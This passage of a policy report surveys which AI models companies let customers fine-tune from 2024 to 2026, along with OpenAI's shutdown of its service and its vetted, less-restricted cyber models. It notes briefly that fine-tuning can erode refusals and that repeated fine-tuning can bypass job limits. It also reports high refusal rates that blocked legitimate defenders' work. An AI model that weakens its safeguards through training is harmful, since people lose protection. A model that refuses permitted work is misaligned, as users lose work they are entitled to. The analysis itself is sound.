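Neither the frameworks nor the laws name a model that a company must keep closed to fine-tuning, so each company decides which models to offer. Product documentation and shutdown notices record those decisions fairly well, with model names and dates, but they are much weaker evidence of motives. A company might keep a model off its fine-tuning service because the model is dangerous, because training it is expensive or because few customers asked for it, and outsiders would see the same product list in each case. The record also can't show how much misuse went undetected, since a service may have no known abuse either because its customers were honest or because its detection was poor.

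### Older models for training, newer ones for prompting

In 2024, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o, its flagship model at the time, after testing the feature with a handful of trusted partners for a couple of months. OpenAI said developers had requested it more than almost any other feature. One partner, Cosine, trained a copy on examples of software engineers at work and got the best results to that point on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs.

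A year later this was no longer true. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed the models that outsiders could fine-tune, and it did so again in November.

| Developer | Open to fine-tuning, July 2025 | Open to fine-tuning, November 2025 | Flagship, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
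| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and two "Flash-Lite" models | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and o4-mini | GPT-4.1 (three sizes) and o4-mini | GPT-5 |
| xAI | None listed | None listed | Grok 4 |

Google was the only one of the four providers that let customers fine-tune its flagship model. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published their flagships' weights without tamper-resistant safeguards, so anyone with enough hardware could fine-tune those models too.

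The newest models that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, date from April 2025, only about four months before GPT-5. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology, so its product list matched what Bowen and colleagues recommend, but that doesn't show that OpenAI was following any such rule. Anthropic, for example, also offered only a small model, and a formal finding of danger can't have been its original reason. Claude 3 Haiku became available for fine-tuning in 2024, before Anthropic had decided that any of its models needed the protections in its 2025 report.

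The tables may also be incomplete. The November list omits GPT-4o. But in February 2026, the Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that Microsoft would become the only provider of GPT-4o fine-tuning in April, which suggests that OpenAI sold it until then. The institute noted that Anthropic and Google had safety mitigations, but it reported no tests of them.

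### Google, Anthropic and Amazon in 2026

Google's customers soon fell behind the newest models as well. In the spring of 2026, a customer with a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live product asked in a Google forum thread, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, how to plan for the model's shutdown on June 17. The customer wrote that Google had not yet opened any Gemini 3 model to supervised fine-tuning. In another thread, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a user wrote that Google had since moved the shutdown to October 17. The user also asked whether fine-tuned copies would stop working on the same day. In a third thread, *Request*, a customer expected to have to move to "entirely different platforms & models" if Google gave no timeline.

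By mid-June, Google had opened fine-tuning for some newer models. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) summarizes Google's documentation, under which customers could train Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 series. The "Pro" in the title is 2.5 Pro, which was due to close in October. Customers could therefore train a recent model from Google's faster and cheaper Flash line, but no newer Pro model. If Google kept to its October date and added no newer Pro model, customers can no longer train any model in that line. The delay in offering one can be explained without safety concerns, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was still in preview when the first customer asked about it.

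Less is documented about Anthropic and Amazon. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reported in May that business customers could still fine-tune Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, but he did not name the model. Microsoft's catalog gives some indication of which Claude models Anthropic lets customers prompt but not train. Microsoft sells access to Claude models up to Opus 4.7 and, for selected customers, a preview of Claude Mythos. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* does not list any of them among the models customers can train.

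### OpenAI closes its platform

OpenAI had the best-documented fine-tuning service of any developer, and it is closing the service in stages. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI notified its customers of this timetable:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start a job |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start a job |
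| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start new jobs |
| When OpenAI retires each base model | Fine-tuned copies of that model stop working |

Under these rules, access depends on a customer's recent use, not on their identity or purpose. A vaccine laboratory that first applied in June 2026 would have been turned away, while a dishonest customer who had used a copy regularly could keep training until January. The notice concerns "self-serve" fine-tuning, which leaves open whether OpenAI will still train models for selected customers under private contracts.

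OpenAI had already begun to retire the models themselves. In April 2026, it scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for shutdown on October 23. Customers in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* pointed out that o4-mini was the only model left for reinforcement fine-tuning, so that method presumably ended at OpenAI in October. Active customers seem to be able to train only the two larger sizes of GPT-4.1 now. OpenAI recommends replacing the retired models with newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, which customers can prompt but not fine-tune.

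If the biotechnology company already had a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, its classifier would keep working after January. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. But the company could not retrain its copy when its scientists added a new category of experiment. OpenAI would also have to keep monitoring the copies still in use.

### The reason OpenAI gave

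OpenAI gives no reason for the closure on its deprecation page or in the notice in its supervised fine-tuning guide. In an email to developers, which Sawers quotes, the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. It added that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" and that fewer uses therefore require fine-tuning. OpenAI mentioned no safety concern in the passages Sawers quotes.

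Some people who build AI products agree with this account. Sawers cites Rinat Abdullin, a consultant, who considers fine-tuning effective but too expensive, risky and slow compared with better prompts and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring software, says a few specialist companies, such as the coding firms Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while everyone else has moved to improving the software around the model.

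The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's choice of models may have partly caused the fall in demand. By May 2026, its customers could fine-tune only models that were about a year old, so anyone who wanted the best results had a reason to prompt a newer one instead. OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning in a 2025 guide for businesses. Microsoft saw enough demand to keep selling it. In February, davevoutila wrote that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of Microsoft's most popular OpenAI models.

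Customers have suggested other motives. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a forum user wondered whether OpenAI wanted to save money, and a user in the longer thread thought it was short of computing power. Neither offered evidence. A safety motive would be equally speculative, and the closure would be an odd safety measure because it probably took little dangerous capability away from anyone. GPT-4.1 was more than 16 months old when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by much less than that. The closure is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI would do with fine-tuning access to a model it considered dangerous.

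### Microsoft goes further than OpenAI

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its own schedule, and existing customers can fine-tune some of them for longer than at OpenAI. Microsoft stopped letting new customers fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini when it retired the base models in October 2026. It plans to let existing customers fine-tune them until at least April 2027 and to keep the fine-tuned models running until October 2027.

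Microsoft (2026) also announced on May 30, about three weeks after OpenAI's notice, that reinforcement fine-tuning of a newer model, GPT-5, was moving from preview to general availability, though only for customers it approves. In its documentation, Microsoft describes the access as "by invitation only" and tells interested customers to contact their account team.

This may be the closest publicly known case to the one Bowen and colleagues had in mind. Reinforcement fine-tuning applies to reasoning models, so invited customers can apparently train the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI treats as potentially dangerous. Approval by invitation resembles the large corporate contracts that Greenblatt proposed. But Microsoft does not publish its approval criteria. Its announcement covers compliance and guaranteed service levels but does not mention any test of what customers could train GPT-5 to do.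 Either company may have run such tests without publishing them.

Customers with access have a fair amount of freedom in how they train. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement job when it has cost $5,000, but only to protect the customer's budget, and the customer can resume training with no further cap. For supervised jobs, customers can set the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. They can also fine-tune an OpenAI model that they have already fine-tuned, which would get around any limit on the length of a single job.

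The next table shows, for each company, who could start a fine-tuning job on a closed model in December 2026, based on the most recent schedules or reports.

| Seller | Who can start a job | Models | Earliest planned end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Recently active customers | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft | Existing fine-tuning customers | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 (three sizes), o4-mini | April 2027 |
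| Microsoft | Invited customers | GPT-5 | February 6, 2027, when the base model retires |
| Google | Cloud customers | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite (as of June) | Unknown |
| Amazon | Business customers | A Claude model (as of May) | Unknown |

None of the models named here is its developer's best.

### A less restricted model without training access

OpenAI has meanwhile developed another way to serve customers whose legitimate work triggers refusals. It gives vetted customers a version of the model that refuses less, without letting them access the weights or train the model themselves.

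In August 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, for vetted defenders and expanded Daybreak, its access program for such customers. Many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On September 1, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber features at first. OpenAI planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, a tier of its Daybreak program. The model came out on September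 3, first for organizations in the Daybreak program and then for paying ChatGPT users and developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Most customers get a model that refuses advanced hacking work. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says that Astra was trained to apply a stricter boundary to users flagged as high-risk. OpenAI can therefore make one model behave differently for different customers, which used to be a reason for fine-tuning, but OpenAI decides what the differences are.

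This arrangement is easier to test than a fine-tuning service because OpenAI has to evaluate only a few settings of one model. If testers find a weakness, OpenAI can retrain that model for everybody. It can also move a suspicious customer to a stricter setting without deleting anything. The arrangement also avoids a problem particular to models like Astra. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depends partly on training that makes the model respect security restrictions and stay within its assigned task when no malicious user is involved. A customer's fine-tuning might weaken this behavior along with the refusals, though OpenAI has not published a test of this.

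Vetted customers still have access to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's published results on building exploits come from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so an insider or a thief with such an account could get far more help with exploits than an ordinary user. OpenAI acknowledged to Axios that the limits on customers outside the program would block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. Its safeguards may also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. When the monitor for unauthorized actions pauses a task, ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

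A permissive model also replaces only one use of fine-tuning. It helps a security firm whose requests the standard model refuses, but not the biotechnology company, which wants a model trained on its categories and shorthand, or a customer who wants a small, cheap model that does one job well.

OpenAI announced the closure of its fine-tuning platform in May and first told Axios in August that Astra might reach the Critical level, so Astra's restrictions do not explain the closure. According to Sawers, OpenAI will not add new models to the platform before it closes, so customers will not be able to fine-tune Astra there.

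### Moving to open-weight models

Customers who still need to fine-tune a model increasingly have to use open-weight ones, and the large cloud companies make this fairly easy. In late 2025, Microsoft began to offer managed fine-tuning of open models, charging by the token as it does for OpenAI's. The models now include Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. The property company CoStar uses a fine-tuned Ministral-3B for home searches on Homes.com, where a small model keeps costs down and can handle heavy traffic. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers versions of Google's Gemma 4 with up to 31 billion parameters. Thinking Machines' Tinker is another hosted option.

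Google's service also supports distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Google recommends it for tasks that need step-by-step reasoning, including scientific and medical questions. Distillation recovers some of the capability that a customer gives up by training a small model. It should pass on much less of the larger model's dangerous knowledge than of its ordinary skill, as long as safeguards keep the larger model refusing dangerous requests while the customer collects its answers.

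The models on Microsoft's list have between 3 and 70 billion parameters and are well below the frontier, but they are probably capable enough to sort laboratory write-ups. A company that downloads the weights gives up the provider's support, but its confidential records stay on its machines and the provider cannot retire the model.

A dishonest customer who downloads the weights gets the same independence, and no provider can see what they do with the model. If OpenAI found less abuse of fine-tuned models after January 2027, fewer people might be misusing models, or the same people might have moved to private hardware.

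Security firms and vaccine developers have the hardest choice because they may need both a frontier model and training on their own data. A firm in the Daybreak program can use Astra for advanced security work, but it can give Astra its own code and past incidents only in prompts. The firm can train an open-weight model on that material instead, but the base model will be months behind the frontier.
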